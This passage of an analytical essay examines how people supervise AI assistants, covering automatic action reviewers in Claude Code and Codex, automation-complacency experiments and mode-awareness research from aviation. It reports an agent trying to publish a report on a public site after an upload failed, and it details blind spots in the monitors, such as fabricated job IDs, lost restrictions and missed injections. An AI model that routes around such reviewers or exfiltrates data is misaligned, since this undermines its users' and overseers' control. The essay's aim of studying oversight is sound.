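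The claim about responsibility doesn't depend entirely on that result. Even if most users caught the misfiled invoice, each could correct only their own budget, while the company that built the assistant could stop it from making the same mistake in everyone's inbox.

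## The view that software should do the checking

If a company's software checks each action before the assistant carries it out, the company can stop the same mistake in every inbox at once. People who favour this approach want assistants to do routine work in the background and rarely interrupt their users. They assume that attention is scarce, so every question about a harmless action leaves the user less able to deal with a harmful one.

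### Calm technology

The idea is much older than AI agents. In *The Coming Age of Calm Technology* (1996), Mark Weiser and John Seely Brown of the research centre Xerox PARC predicted that the usual arrangement of one computer per person would be overtaken by many computers per person some time around 2005 to 2020. They argued that computers that were everywhere would have to stay out of the way. They wanted designers to make more use of the periphery, meaning the things people are attuned to without deliberately attending to them. Drivers, for example, don't listen to the engine, but they notice at once if it makes an odd noise. Calm technology stays at the edge of attention, moves to the centre when it is needed, and then moves back.

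One of their examples is the Dangling String, by the artist Natalie Jeremijenko, an eight-foot plastic string that hung from a small motor in the ceiling. The motor twitched whenever data passed through a nearby network cable. When the network was busy, the string whirled noisily, so people in the surrounding offices could tell why their computers were slow without opening a program.

Weiser and Brown wanted people to be "serene and in control" and to choose for themselves what to bring to the centre of attention. They did not want to hide what computers were doing. But their example of an engine works because its sound changes when something goes wrong. An assistant that misfiles an invoice gives no such sign, so something else has to detect the error. In several recent products, a second AI model checks for such errors.

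### How many questions a day

Suppose an assistant takes 300 actions during an eight-hour working day. If it asks the user to approve 5% of them, the user gets 15 questions, or one every 32 minutes. If it asks about 50%, the user gets 150, or one about every three minutes. If a careful answer takes 20 seconds, the user spends five minutes a day answering in the first case and 50 in the second, not counting the time it takes to get back to other work.

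Even the lower rate is a problem for work that runs overnight, because a single request for approval can hold up everything until morning. If each action has an independent 5% chance of needing approval, a job of 100 actions has a 0.6% chance of finishing without a request.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a snapshot of 10,000 actions that Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, took inside OpenAI. Under manual approval, 720 of them would have interrupted someone. With a second AI agent reviewing those 720, only three interrupted anyone. At the same rates, an assistant taking 300 actions a day would ask its user about 22 questions a day under manual approval and one every 11 days under automatic review. OpenAI notes that the ratios depend on the work and the settings, and nobody has published equivalent figures for an inbox.

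People who get too many questions also find ways to stop them. Trębacz and colleagues found that some users at OpenAI had told Codex to run any command starting with the word "python" without asking. A Python program can do almost anything, so that rule leaves very few limits on what Codex can do. Others turn the checks off completely. This may be the best argument for automatic review, because the alternative for these users is no review.

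### How auto mode works

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built auto mode for Claude Code, an agent that edits a programmer's files and runs commands on their computer. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, explains the design with cases adapted from the company's incident log. In one, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches", which are parallel versions of a project's code. Claude listed the branches on the shared server, picked those whose names matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them.

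Before Claude acts on anything it reads, a scanner checks files, web pages and other tool results for prompt injection, instructions that an attacker has planted in the content to take control of the agent. If the scanner finds something suspicious, it leaves the text in place and adds a warning to Claude to distrust it and keep to what the user asked for.

When Claude proposes an action, Claude Code first applies any rules the user has set, such as "always ask before this command". While auto mode is on, it ignores very broad permissions, such as one for "python". Most reading and most edits to files in the project folder then go ahead without further review, partly because programmers keep earlier versions of their files and can compare them. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, a separate model that allows or blocks the action.

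The classifier mainly receives the user's messages and the commands Claude has issued. According to the current documentation, it also receives the project's file of standing instructions. Anthropic leaves out Claude's own explanations because they might persuade the classifier that the user had "implicitly approved" something. It also leaves out the contents of files and web pages, so an attacker's text can't reach the classifier that way. As a result, if a user says "cancel my job" and Claude issues a command to cancel job abc123, the classifier has no way to distinguish a job number Claude looked up from one it made up.

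The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement, leaning towards blocking. If the result is to block, it checks the same material again, reasoning in writing, which clears most of the false alarms. It would block the command to delete the branches because the request was vague, the deletion could not be undone, and the user might have meant only the copies on their own computer.

The default rules cover four broad areas:

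- destroying data or sending it outside the organisation
- weakening security, for example by switching off logging
- trusting things without good reason, such as running unknown code or searching for passwords
- skipping required reviews or interfering with other people's work

A block does not usually end the task. Claude receives the reason for the block and an instruction to find a safer method, not to work around the restriction. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case at the company where Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do next.

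After Claude Code blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, it goes back to asking the user for approval. This safeguard works only if the user is present. According to Anthropic's documentation, when an unattended run reaches either limit and has no way to ask anyone, Claude Code still refuses the blocked action but lets Claude continue the rest of the job.

Users can lift many blocks by asking for the exact action. A request to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise Claude to overwrite the code's shared history, but an explicit request to overwrite it does. Other blocks stay in place whatever the user says. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve data exfiltration, such as sending code or passwords to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

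A user can also add a restriction in conversation, such as "wait until I review before deploying". The classifier will then block a deployment even if Claude treats the review as done. But the classifier finds the restriction by rereading the conversation each time, so the restriction can be lost when the software shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a permanent rule for any restriction that must be guaranteed.

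### How OpenAI's Auto-review differs

Codex works inside a sandbox, which limits the files and network connections its commands can use. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that actions within the sandbox go ahead without review. When Codex needs to do something outside it, a second Codex agent reviews the request in place of the user. According to Trębacz and colleagues, one reason for using a separate reviewer is that the main agent's training rewards it for finishing the task, which creates pressure to treat an approval as one more obstacle.

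OpenAI gives its reviewer more information than Anthropic gives its classifier. The reviewer sees the main agent's visible messages and the results of its tools, and it can look things up, though it rarely does. This makes it easier to check where a job number came from, but it also exposes the reviewer to whatever an attacker has written in a file. When Anthropic tried giving its classifier Claude's messages and the tool results as well, the classifier became worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

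After three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, Codex stops its current turn. The user can approve one refused action for a single retry, but the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse it.

### From coding to everyday work

Automatic review became a default within five months. Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview on 24 March 2026 and made it available to all Claude Code users on 10 July (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the individual and small-team plans (Hall, *PSA*, 2026). People who had already chosen another default kept it, though some got a one-time prompt asking whether to switch. Interactive Claude Code sessions now start in auto mode on every plan, with exceptions such as organisations that have special settings for health data.

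On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps the following week, again on the individual and team plans. These apps include Cowork, which can prepare spreadsheets, fill in web forms and run scheduled tasks in the cloud while the user's computer is off. Meta's Muse already had its own reviewer, Sentinel.

Anthropic's evidence for the change comes from coding. In its tests, the classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than human testers did, but the company says the data apply specifically to Claude Code. For browser work, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* advises users to "stay close" when a task involves money, important files or messages sent in their name. The advice is sensible, but such tasks make up a large share of what people would want an assistant to do in their email and documents.

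Some of the companies that Anthropic presents as success stories make a similar distinction. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at Garner Health, uses auto mode in every session but has set it not to approve Slack messages or emails. Kai Zhou, an engineer at Nuro, uses it for all his own coding but switches back to manual approval when Claude comments on a colleague's work.

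### Limiting what the assistant can reach

Supporters of automatic review expect to combine it with other safeguards, such as limits on access. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides the risk of an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. A reviewer makes harmful actions less likely to go ahead, and limits on access reduce the damage when the agent and the reviewer are both wrong. If an assistant can read the supplier's mail but can't message the team, it can't send the team a wrong total, even if it misreads the invoices.

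Limits of this kind also reduce the number of approval requests. In the OpenAI snapshot, 9,280 of the 10,000 actions needed no approval because they stayed inside the sandbox. If routine actions trigger too many reviews, OpenAI advises users to adjust the sandbox first, with narrow exceptions for work they do often.

Sandboxes suit coding better than email, though. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes a sandbox, enforced by the operating system, that restricts the commands Claude runs on a computer. It does not cover connected services, which are how an assistant usually reaches a mailbox or calendar. Limits on those services have to come from each account's permissions, such as Muse's option to read a service without changing anything. Claude in Chrome goes further and rules out some actions in every mode, including making purchases and permanently deleting emails.

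In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on Anthropic's announcement of the same name, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that automatic review is better than constantly asking people for approval. He is less convinced that it can stop prompt injection. A harmful software package might come with instructions that look like an ordinary step in running a project's tests, and Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could recognise the danger. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

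### Mistakes that only the user would recognise

The rules in auto mode and Auto-review describe actions that would worry almost anyone, such as leaking passwords or wiping a shared drive, and misfiling an invoice is not that kind of action. If an inbox assistant followed Claude Code's rules, the classifier would receive the user's request to tidy up and the command to archive a message, but not the text of either invoice. If the budget were a file in the project folder, the assistant could enter $4,800 without review. OpenAI's reviewer could receive both amounts, but its instructions are about preventing serious harm, which probably wouldn't include a wrong figure in a budget.

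A company could have the reviewer check more, for example by comparing each figure with the message it came from. That might well catch the invoice, but the reviewer would also have to read more text written by strangers and would probably raise more false alarms.

Consent is harder to check. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Sometimes the relevant fact isn't written down anywhere. The user may have settled on a different price with the supplier by phone, or may want to tell their manager about the budget before the team hears. An automatic reviewer can't find that in the mailbox, so it would have to detect that something might be missing and hold the message until the user replies. This brings back some of the interruptions that automatic review was meant to remove.

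Supporters can fairly reply that a tired user would also miss many of these mistakes, so the software only has to do better than that user. But they need to show that it does so for the errors users care about in their own mail and files, including those only the user could recognise. A high score at blocking dangerous commands isn't enough evidence, because a user who knows about the phone call may catch an error that the software has no way to detect.

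## Do people keep checking an assistant that usually works?

A user has to check the assistant's work to catch an error like that, but may have stopped checking after two months of correctly filed mail. Psychologists have studied this lapse, called automation complacency, since the early 1990s, mostly with simulated aircraft. Their experiments explain fairly well when people stop watching. In newer research on AI tools, people often do check but still miss the error because they check the wrong thing.

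### Three jobs at once

Much of the later work builds on the experiments in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Forty people each did four half-hour sessions of a flight simulation on a PC. They did a manual tracking task, managed the fuel and monitored an automated system that looked for malfunctions, all at the same time. The system missed some malfunctions, which participants had to catch themselves.

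For some participants, the system detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. Participants with the varying system caught 82% of the malfunctions it missed, while those with the constant system caught 33%. The difference emerged after about 20 minutes.

When monitoring was their only job, participants caught nearly every failure, whether or not the system's reliability was steady. They could evidently read the display, but doing two other jobs at the same time made them miss failures.

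The experiment shows that people watch a system less closely when its performance doesn't change. It doesn't prove that good automation makes people careless, because the steady systems included poor ones. An email assistant's performance may change after an update, but no company would periodically make it worse to keep its users alert.

Real autopilots also fail much less often than this system did. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), Molloy and Parasuraman had the automation fail once. Only about half of the people who were doing several tasks at once noticed the failure. Their test is closer to the case of an assistant that handles hundreds of messages correctly and then misfiles one invoice.

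The early studies always put the automated task at the edge of the screen, away from the manual work, so people may have monitored it poorly because they weren't looking there. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) tested this in *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency* by moving the task to the centre, but monitoring did not improve. Watching a gauge isn't much like checking a list of archived messages, but the result suggests that a more prominent activity panel may not be enough.

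### Where the attention goes

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the research and explains the findings in terms of attention. People have limited attention to divide among their tasks. They have to attend to a manual task because it goes wrong as soon as they neglect it. An automated task can run without their attention while the automation is working, so their attention drifts to the manual ones. How far it drifts depends on the automation, the workload and the person.

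Skipping checks is also self-reinforcing. Each time someone skips a check and nothing bad happens, they have a little more reason to skip the next one. Noticing a failure gives them a reason to check more, but they are less likely to notice one if they have stopped checking.

On this account, complacency and automation bias overlap. A user may never open the archive, or may read the supplier's correction and still trust the wrong figure. In both cases, the user has given the assistant's work less attention than it needed.

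Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. One explanation, based on their model, is that practice with a system that usually works consists mostly of checks that find nothing. After 200 tidy-ups without a problem, a user has learned not to bother opening the archive. Parasuraman and Manzey also found that training and instructions did not prevent automation bias, which affected teams as well as individuals. Having a colleague look over the budget may therefore help less than it seems, since the colleague may be just as inclined to trust the assistant's figure.

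Some safety researchers object to the concept of complacency. In *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued that the word renames a failure without explaining it. If an investigator says that a crew missed a warning because they were complacent, and the only evidence of complacency is that they missed the warning, the explanation is circular. Calling people complacent also blames them for problems with the work itself.

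This is a fair criticism of accident reports that offer the word as the whole explanation. It is less damaging to the experiments, because the researchers changed the number of jobs or the steadiness of the system and then measured how many failures people missed. The attention model is more open to the objection. If personal, situational and technical factors all interact, someone can explain almost any result afterwards by saying that one of them must have been stronger. The model is most useful where it makes a definite prediction, such as that people will miss more failures when a manual task competes for their attention.

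### Checking code that looks fine

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how people check the work of an AI agent. They began by interviewing 12 regular users of generative AI. One said they checked a system's work at first, then let it take over once it seemed to be doing well. Another scrolled through YouTube while Codex worked in the background. Some knew they weren't checking and put this down to a lack of discipline. Others realised only when something went visibly wrong, such as an AI citing an article that didn't exist.

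In the main experiment, 36 people who knew at least basic Python supervised a coding agent through six short tasks each. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it contained an error but passed a set of automatic checks. In the remaining two, it failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run their own examples and question the agent. They were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions and that passing them did not guarantee correct code.

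Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent errors for which the researchers had a result. In 34 (79%) of the 43 cases where they failed, they still rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

One task was to add up members' charges at a business that sometimes gave refunds. The agent's code ignored the refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work might not reveal this. A participant could find the error by entering a charge and an equal refund for the same member and checking whether the total was zero.

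Dissanayake and colleagues traced what people did in each task, and their counts show where checking broke down in the 43 failures:

| What the participant did | Failures |
| --- | --- |
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Checked only in a general way, for example by rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the error but misread it | 5 |
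| Recognised the error but did not fix it | 4 |

Laziness explains few of these failures, since participants did some extra checking in 65 of the 71 tasks. They most often lacked a specific idea of what might be wrong. They fixed the error in 26 of the 40 tasks where they tested a particular risk, but in only two of the other 31. Better-aimed checks may not account for the whole difference, because some errors were probably easier both to suspect and to fix.

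The second half of the session also supports this. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. They then did extra checks about as often as before, but fixed 18 of 35 silent errors, up from 10 of 36. More of their checks addressed the actual requirements, and they were better at recognising what the results meant. They may also have become used to the tasks or started to expect tricks. One participant said the results suggested there might be "a trap in the questions". Average confidence fell only slightly, from 4.17 to 4.09.

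Programmers who knew Python better fixed more of the silent errors. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. This is mildly encouraging for email, because most people are experts on their own affairs. But experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, which suggests that months of using an assistant won't, by themselves, make anyone better at catching its mistakes.

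How thoroughly participants felt they had checked was a somewhat better guide to whether they had caught an error than how confident they were. Sixteen participants caught one silent error and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking almost a point higher on a five-point scale for the one they caught. Participants also spent longer on tasks where they fixed the error (10.8 minutes versus 5.8), though some of that time may have gone into fixing it. Eye movements and heart measurements were not reliable signs of success, so software that used a camera or watch to detect careless checking would probably make many mistakes.

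The agent in this experiment was wrong in four tasks out of six, so it wasn't really an assistant that usually works. Participants also had no competing job, and the instructions had warned them about the checks. All of this should have made them more alert than someone with a dependable assistant and an afternoon full of meetings. On the other hand, they were checking code that didn't matter to them, and one said the tasks felt low-stakes.

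The 39% also depends heavily on the choice of errors. Nine out of 12 people fixed the refund error, but only one out of 12 fixed an error that merged back-to-back classes into a single booking because the code used "less than or equal to" instead of "less than". The misfiled invoice seems more like the refund error. A user who compares the two emails will probably see the problem, but they need a reason to compare them.

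### After a visible failure

A visible failure might give people a reason to check. When a silent error came directly after a task that had failed the checks, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the failure made people more careful and that a single success undid the effect.

That would fit the attention model well, but the 11 tasks came from just six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. Participants who had not yet seen a visible failure in a round fixed roughly four silent errors in ten. If the extra care had simply worn off, the six people should have returned to about that rate and fixed four or five errors, but they fixed only one. Perhaps a success after a failure is especially reassuring, but chance or the difficulty of the tasks could also explain much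 of the gap.

If the effect is real, a user whose assistant apologises for misfiling an invoice on Monday may check its work more closely on Tuesday but not at all by Thursday. Companies would therefore do better to have the assistant offer a permanent rule, such as leaving all supplier mail in the inbox, while the user is still annoyed about the mistake.

### When someone will ask questions

Employees might check more carefully if they expect to have to defend the result. In *When humans stop thinking*, Le and Kunz (2026) ran six experiments with 1,370 participants to test this. Each participant imagined doing an office or customer-service job with AI, read the correct information, and then reviewed AI output that contained an error.

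Several of the tasks resembled the work of an embedded assistant. In one experiment, the AI wrote a promotional email for a car dealer and stated that an online-only offer was also valid in the showroom. In another, it scheduled appointments at a clinic and left out a break the doctor had requested. Some participants read that they were responsible for checking thoroughly and, in the first experiment, that they would also have to justify their decisions to a manager. Others read that a basic check was enough.

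In all six experiments, people who felt less accountable for checking reported more complacency. In the three that examined whether people accepted or rejected the output, more complacent people were also more likely to accept errors. The first of these also included correct output, and complacency made no difference to whether people accepted it. One experiment used 160 retail workers, and their years of experience did not change the result.

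Workload mattered here, as it had in the flight simulator. When participants handled a customer's refund, feeling unaccountable was clearly linked to complacency only if the procedure was complicated and they imagined having several other urgent tasks. Similarly, in the clinic experiment, complacent people were less willing to check the schedule if their work was closely tied to other people's, but not if they worked alone. Le and Kunz think people in teams assume someone else will check.

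The last experiment used a warranty claim to compare two kinds of performance review. Complacent participants were more inclined than others to trust an incorrect letter when they expected the company to judge them on whether they followed the procedure, but not when they expected it to judge them on the outcome. An employer might therefore get little from making staff tick a box that says "I have reviewed this", and more from judging them on whether the figures are right.

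The six experiments agree, but their methods weaken the evidence. Participants imagined the manager and the workload, and rated their own complacency. The main analyses also use how accountable participants said they felt, instead of comparing the groups that read different instructions. Conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more, whatever instructions they read. Even with other factors included, the models explain at most 16% of the differences in complacency.

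The owner of a private inbox has no manager to answer to but does live with the outcome, which is the kind of accountability that seemed to help. People may already check a payment from their own bank account more carefully than a figure in a shared budget, but none of the six experiments tested this.

### What experienced users do

Laboratory participants use an agent for about an hour, but Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers people who used Claude Code for their own work in late 2025 and early 2026. Users then had to approve each action unless they changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

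But experienced users also interrupted more. People with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of its turns, where a turn is the work it does between starting and stopping. Among more experienced users, the rate was about 9%. Anthropic thinks this is because beginners approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong.

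That is plausible, and it counts against the idea that people stop supervising an agent once they trust it. But interruptions are a poor measure of how many errors people catch, because people also interrupt for other reasons. The most common reason, behind 32% of interruptions, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because users found Claude slow, stuck or excessive, and some people interrupted because they already had what they needed. Claude sorted the interruptions into these categories.

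The figures also don't measure how many errors went unnoticed. Users interrupt when they notice a problem, so a person could interrupt twice as often and still miss every error that gives no visible sign. People who reach 750 sessions are the ones who liked the tool enough to keep using it. Since the figures are averages, the people who approve everything may not be the ones who interrupt.

Other figures from Anthropic are less reassuring. On its public interface for software developers, humans were involved in some way in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Among the company's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per Claude Code session between August and December 2025. The agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so stepping in less often may have been reasonable.

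These figures date from before automatic review became Claude Code's default. They also came from people who were usually at the keyboard, since half of the agent's turns lasted about 45 seconds or less. When an assistant tidies the inbox overnight, its user isn't there to interrupt it.

### When it makes sense to check less

In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that missing a failure doesn't prove that someone was complacent. A person with several things to watch can't look at all of them all the time, so even someone who monitors them ideally will miss some failures. To call a person complacent, researchers have to work out how often that person should have looked, then show that they looked less often.

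For an inbox, a rough version of the calculation is simple. A check is worth making when

chance of an error × chance that the check catches it × cost of missing it > cost of the check

Suppose that checking the assistant's nightly tidy-up takes two minutes and catches half of the errors, and that each missed error takes three hours to fix. If the assistant makes a mistake one night in 20, a check saves 4.5 minutes of repairs on average, so it is worth making. If it makes a mistake one night in 200, a check saves less than half a minute, and the user would do better to skip it. But if a missed error would take a 40-hour week to fix, a check saves six minutes on average even with the more reliable assistant.

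So people are right to check a reliable assistant less and to save their checks for what matters, and a user who doesn't open the archive every morning is not at fault. The people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed described behaving much as this suggests, checking more when the stakes were high and less when they were in a hurry.

Users don't know the assistant's error rate, and they don't notice silent errors. Someone who never opens the archive will have seen no mistakes after 200 nights, whether the assistant made none or ten. Checking for a while at the start doesn't help much. If the assistant makes a mistake one night in 20 and checks catch half of the mistakes, a user who checks the first ten nights has a 78% chance of finding nothing. After 60 nights of checking, the chance is still 22%. A user could follow the formula perfectly and still stop checking too early, because their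 evidence made the assistant look better than it was.

The objection partly explains the flight simulator results, since it makes sense to look more often at a system whose performance keeps changing. But participants with the changeable system caught 82% of the failures while doing the same two manual jobs as the others, so the workload left room for closer monitoring, unless they did those jobs worse as a result. People also monitored steady systems badly even when some of those systems performed poorly, and a sensible monitor would have watched the poor ones closely. Some of the lapse therefore looks like a real mistake about where to look, although the detection rates alone can't show how much.

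### From the simulator to the inbox

Parasuraman and colleagues found that people monitored automation almost perfectly when they had nothing else to do. That result doesn't apply to a background assistant, which is never the user's main task. Someone using a phone might also be having a conversation or crossing the road. None of these studies looked at phones, and apart from some simulated office jobs, they include little that applies to email.

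The simulator's tasks competed for attention from moment to moment, whereas people can return to an archived email later. The experiments tested how well people divide their attention, so they don't show whether people would go back to check without a prompt.

A trial on real accounts could measure how much people check, using planted errors like the canaries that Mitchell and colleagues suggest. Suppose 300 volunteers let an assistant manage their mail, calendars and shared files for eight weeks. One planted mistake per person every two weeks would give 1,200 in all. The researchers would record when people opened the original messages, estimate how much harm each mistake could do, and compare the checking with what the formula recommends. They could also give half of the volunteers an obvious mistake in week three to see how long a visible failure keeps people alert. The volunteers would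 know about the planted mistakes, so they would probably check more than ordinary users, at least at first.

At the end, each volunteer would look for similar mistakes in a quiet room with nothing else to do. If volunteers caught most of these but had missed the ones at home, attention would be the main problem. If they missed mistakes in both places, the display or their own knowledge would more likely be the cause. If they had checked very little at home but still caught the mistakes that would have done them the most harm, Moray and Inagaki would have a good case that the volunteers had supervised the assistant properly.

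## Do people know what the assistant is doing and what it may do?

People also miss errors they don't know are possible. A user who thinks the assistant can only read their mail won't check for messages it has sent, even if they have time. To know where to look, users need to know which mode the assistant is in and what that mode allows it to do. Research on how people lose track of modes began with text editors, which did nothing until someone pressed a key.

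### The same key, different results

Bravo, a text editor from Xerox PARC in the 1970s, treated typed letters as text in one mode and as commands in another. In a story that programmers tell, someone typed "edit" without noticing that Bravo was in command mode. The E selected everything in the document, the D deleted it, the I switched to inserting text, and the T became the whole document.

A mode error occurs when the user does something that would be right in one mode while the machine is in another. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, cite Donald Norman's point that people make more mistakes when designers "change the rules" from one mode to the next.

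Nadine Sarter and David Woods, then at Ohio State University, thought that this idea no longer fit automated aircraft. People using a word processor work at their own pace, so they have to do something before a mode error can happen, and they usually see the result at once. An automated aircraft can fly from takeoff to landing on settings the crew entered much earlier, and it can change modes without a new command. Pilots may then err by doing nothing, because they haven't realised that the mode has changed, and a wrong setting may have no visible effect for a long time.

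Sarter and Woods therefore shifted their focus from mode error to mode awareness, which includes anticipating what the automation will do next. They published a version of this argument in the journal *Human Factors* in 1995.

### How an aircraft changes mode

In their account, a mode can change for three reasons. The pilot may select a new one. The situation may trigger a change, as when the aircraft reaches an altitude the crew programmed earlier. Or the system may step in to prevent something unsafe. For example, if a pilot of a Boeing 737-300 asks for too steep a climb, the automation switches to another climb mode to keep the aircraft from flying too slowly.

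These causes can combine, and Sarter and Woods think such a combination contributed to the crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore in February 1990. The aircraft had entered "open descent" mode, in which the engines idle and the automation holds the chosen speed by adjusting the pitch of the nose. In this mode, the automation also ignores any altitude limits in the flight plan.

One of the three ways to enter open descent was indirect. Selecting a lower altitude would trigger it if the aircraft was already levelling off near its target altitude. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot didn't know the aircraft had come within 200 feet of its target, and so didn't expect the new altitude to change the mode. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

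Selecting a lower altitude is normal during a descent, but in this case it had an unexpected effect because the aircraft had changed state shortly before. An email user could have the same problem if they answer "yes, go ahead" to a question about one message just after the assistant has moved on to asking about a whole folder.

The aviation researcher Earl Wiener said that crews in automated cockpits most often ask what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next. Sarter and Woods added a fourth question: "how in the world did we get into that mode?"

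### Twenty pilots in a simulator

Sarter and Woods tested how well pilots could answer such questions by having 20 airline pilots each fly an hour-long simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a 737-300. Fourteen had flown this kind of automated cockpit before, for about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing their training for it. An instructor played the other pilot and air traffic control, and asked questions during the flight.

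Fewer than six pilots had trouble with routine jobs such as changing the route. The pilots did much worse in unusual situations. Before takeoff, the instructor asked how they would abandon the takeoff at 40 knots. At that speed the automatic throttle is still driving the engines to full takeoff power, so if the pilot pulls the levers back without disconnecting it, the levers move forward again. Sixteen of the 20 pilots didn't mention disconnecting it. Of the four who did, one thought it was standard procedure and didn't know what it was for.

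Later, pilots had to say how they would leave the automatic approach mode if air traffic control told them to turn away from other traffic. Three pilots knew all three methods, and seven knew none. The researchers also cut off the radio signal that guides the final descent. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking directly at the display where the indicators had disappeared.

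A smaller finding is especially relevant to assistants that take instructions in ordinary language. On 11 occasions, a pilot entered a new target, such as an altitude, but didn't activate a mode for reaching it. Five of the six trainees made this mistake at least once, but only two of the 14 experienced pilots did. Sarter and Woods compare this to speaking to another crew member, who would understand a new altitude as an instruction to go there.

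Experience helped less elsewhere, and the two groups differed greatly on only three of the tasks. Pilots also seemed to overestimate what they knew. "I never knew that I did not know this," one said afterwards.

Sarter and Woods chose situations that would expose gaps in knowledge, so their results don't measure how often pilots lose track of the mode on an ordinary flight. Several of the results come from pilots' answers to questions, and a pilot who forgets a step in an interview might remember it in a real emergency. Still, the pilots were professionals whose employer had trained them on the system. Email users have no such training, though they usually have more than ten seconds to correct a mistake.

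### When two states look the same

Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, use household products and a car to show why better training can't always solve the problem.

The first example is a remote control that works a television, a video recorder, a stereo and a cable box. Someone watching a video gets a phone call and presses "mute", but nothing happens because the remote is still sending commands to the video recorder. The user has misidentified the current mode. The buttons look the same in every mode and the remote has no display, so the user has to remember which device they selected last.

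A user can also wrongly predict what a machine will do next, as Asaf Degani did one rainy night on a highway. Traffic was slow, so he set the cruise control to 40 miles per hour. When the rain stopped, he pressed the accelerator and drove at about 60 for about ten miles, and by then he had forgotten about the cruise control. At his exit he took his foot off the pedal, expecting to coast down the ramp and into the turn. Just below 40 the cruise control took over again, and the car sped into the intersection, where luckily there was no other traffic.

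Andre and Degani trace the problem to two states that a driver couldn't tell apart:

| | Cruise control on, no speed set | Cruise control engaged, driver overriding it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What sets the speed now | The driver's foot | The driver's foot |
| Position of the switches | Same | Same |
| What happens when the driver releases the pedal | The car keeps slowing | The car slows to 40 mph, then holds that speed |

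Even a driver who had memorised the manual couldn't have told from the controls which of these would happen. They would have had to remember pressing a button ten miles earlier. Andre and Degani argue that an interface shouldn't require users to remember such things, and should display whatever they need to predict the machine's behaviour.

Designers can therefore test an assistant by checking whether it can be in two states that look the same to the user but lead it to do different things. The test can reveal a flaw before anyone gets hurt, but designers can't use it to predict how many people will make a mistake, since many drivers would have remembered the cruise control.

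### The mode of an email assistant

For an embedded assistant, the mode includes whether it is on, which accounts it can reach, which actions need approval, and which instructions it still holds. These settings can combine in many ways. Suppose an assistant has five possible connections, each of which can be off, read-only or able to make changes. The user can also allow, forbid or require approval for each of four actions: archiving, deleting, sending and buying. That makes 3⁵ × 3⁴, or 19,683, combinations, not counting any instructions the user gives.

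Users don't have to keep all of those in mind. Before going to bed, a user may only need to know whether the assistant can send email overnight without asking. But the answer might depend on a permission in the email account, an approval rule in the assistant's settings and something the user typed days ago. Each can change for any of Sarter and Woods's three reasons, and "the system" now includes software from several companies, which can update it at any time.

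The simplest part of the assistant's mode is whether it is on, yet even this has led to a lawsuit. In *Thele v. Google*, filed in a federal court in California in November 2025, the plaintiff alleged that Google had turned Gemini on for users of Gmail, Chat and Meet the month before. According to the complaint, users had previously chosen whether to turn it on, but now had to find the setting to turn it off.

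That same month, a separate claim spread online that Google had started using people's email to train Gemini. Google denied it and said that it had not changed anyone's settings and that Gmail's "smart features" had existed for years. The confusion suggests that many people couldn't tell from Gmail itself whether anything had changed. Turning off the smart features also turns off older conveniences, such as sorting promotions into their own tab. A user who wants the tabs may therefore leave on newer AI features that they would have refused if Google had asked about them separately.

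A software company may make an assistant available to office workers overnight, as OpenAI planned to do with Dots on its enterprise plan. A worker would have to notice the change before deciding whether to supervise the assistant.

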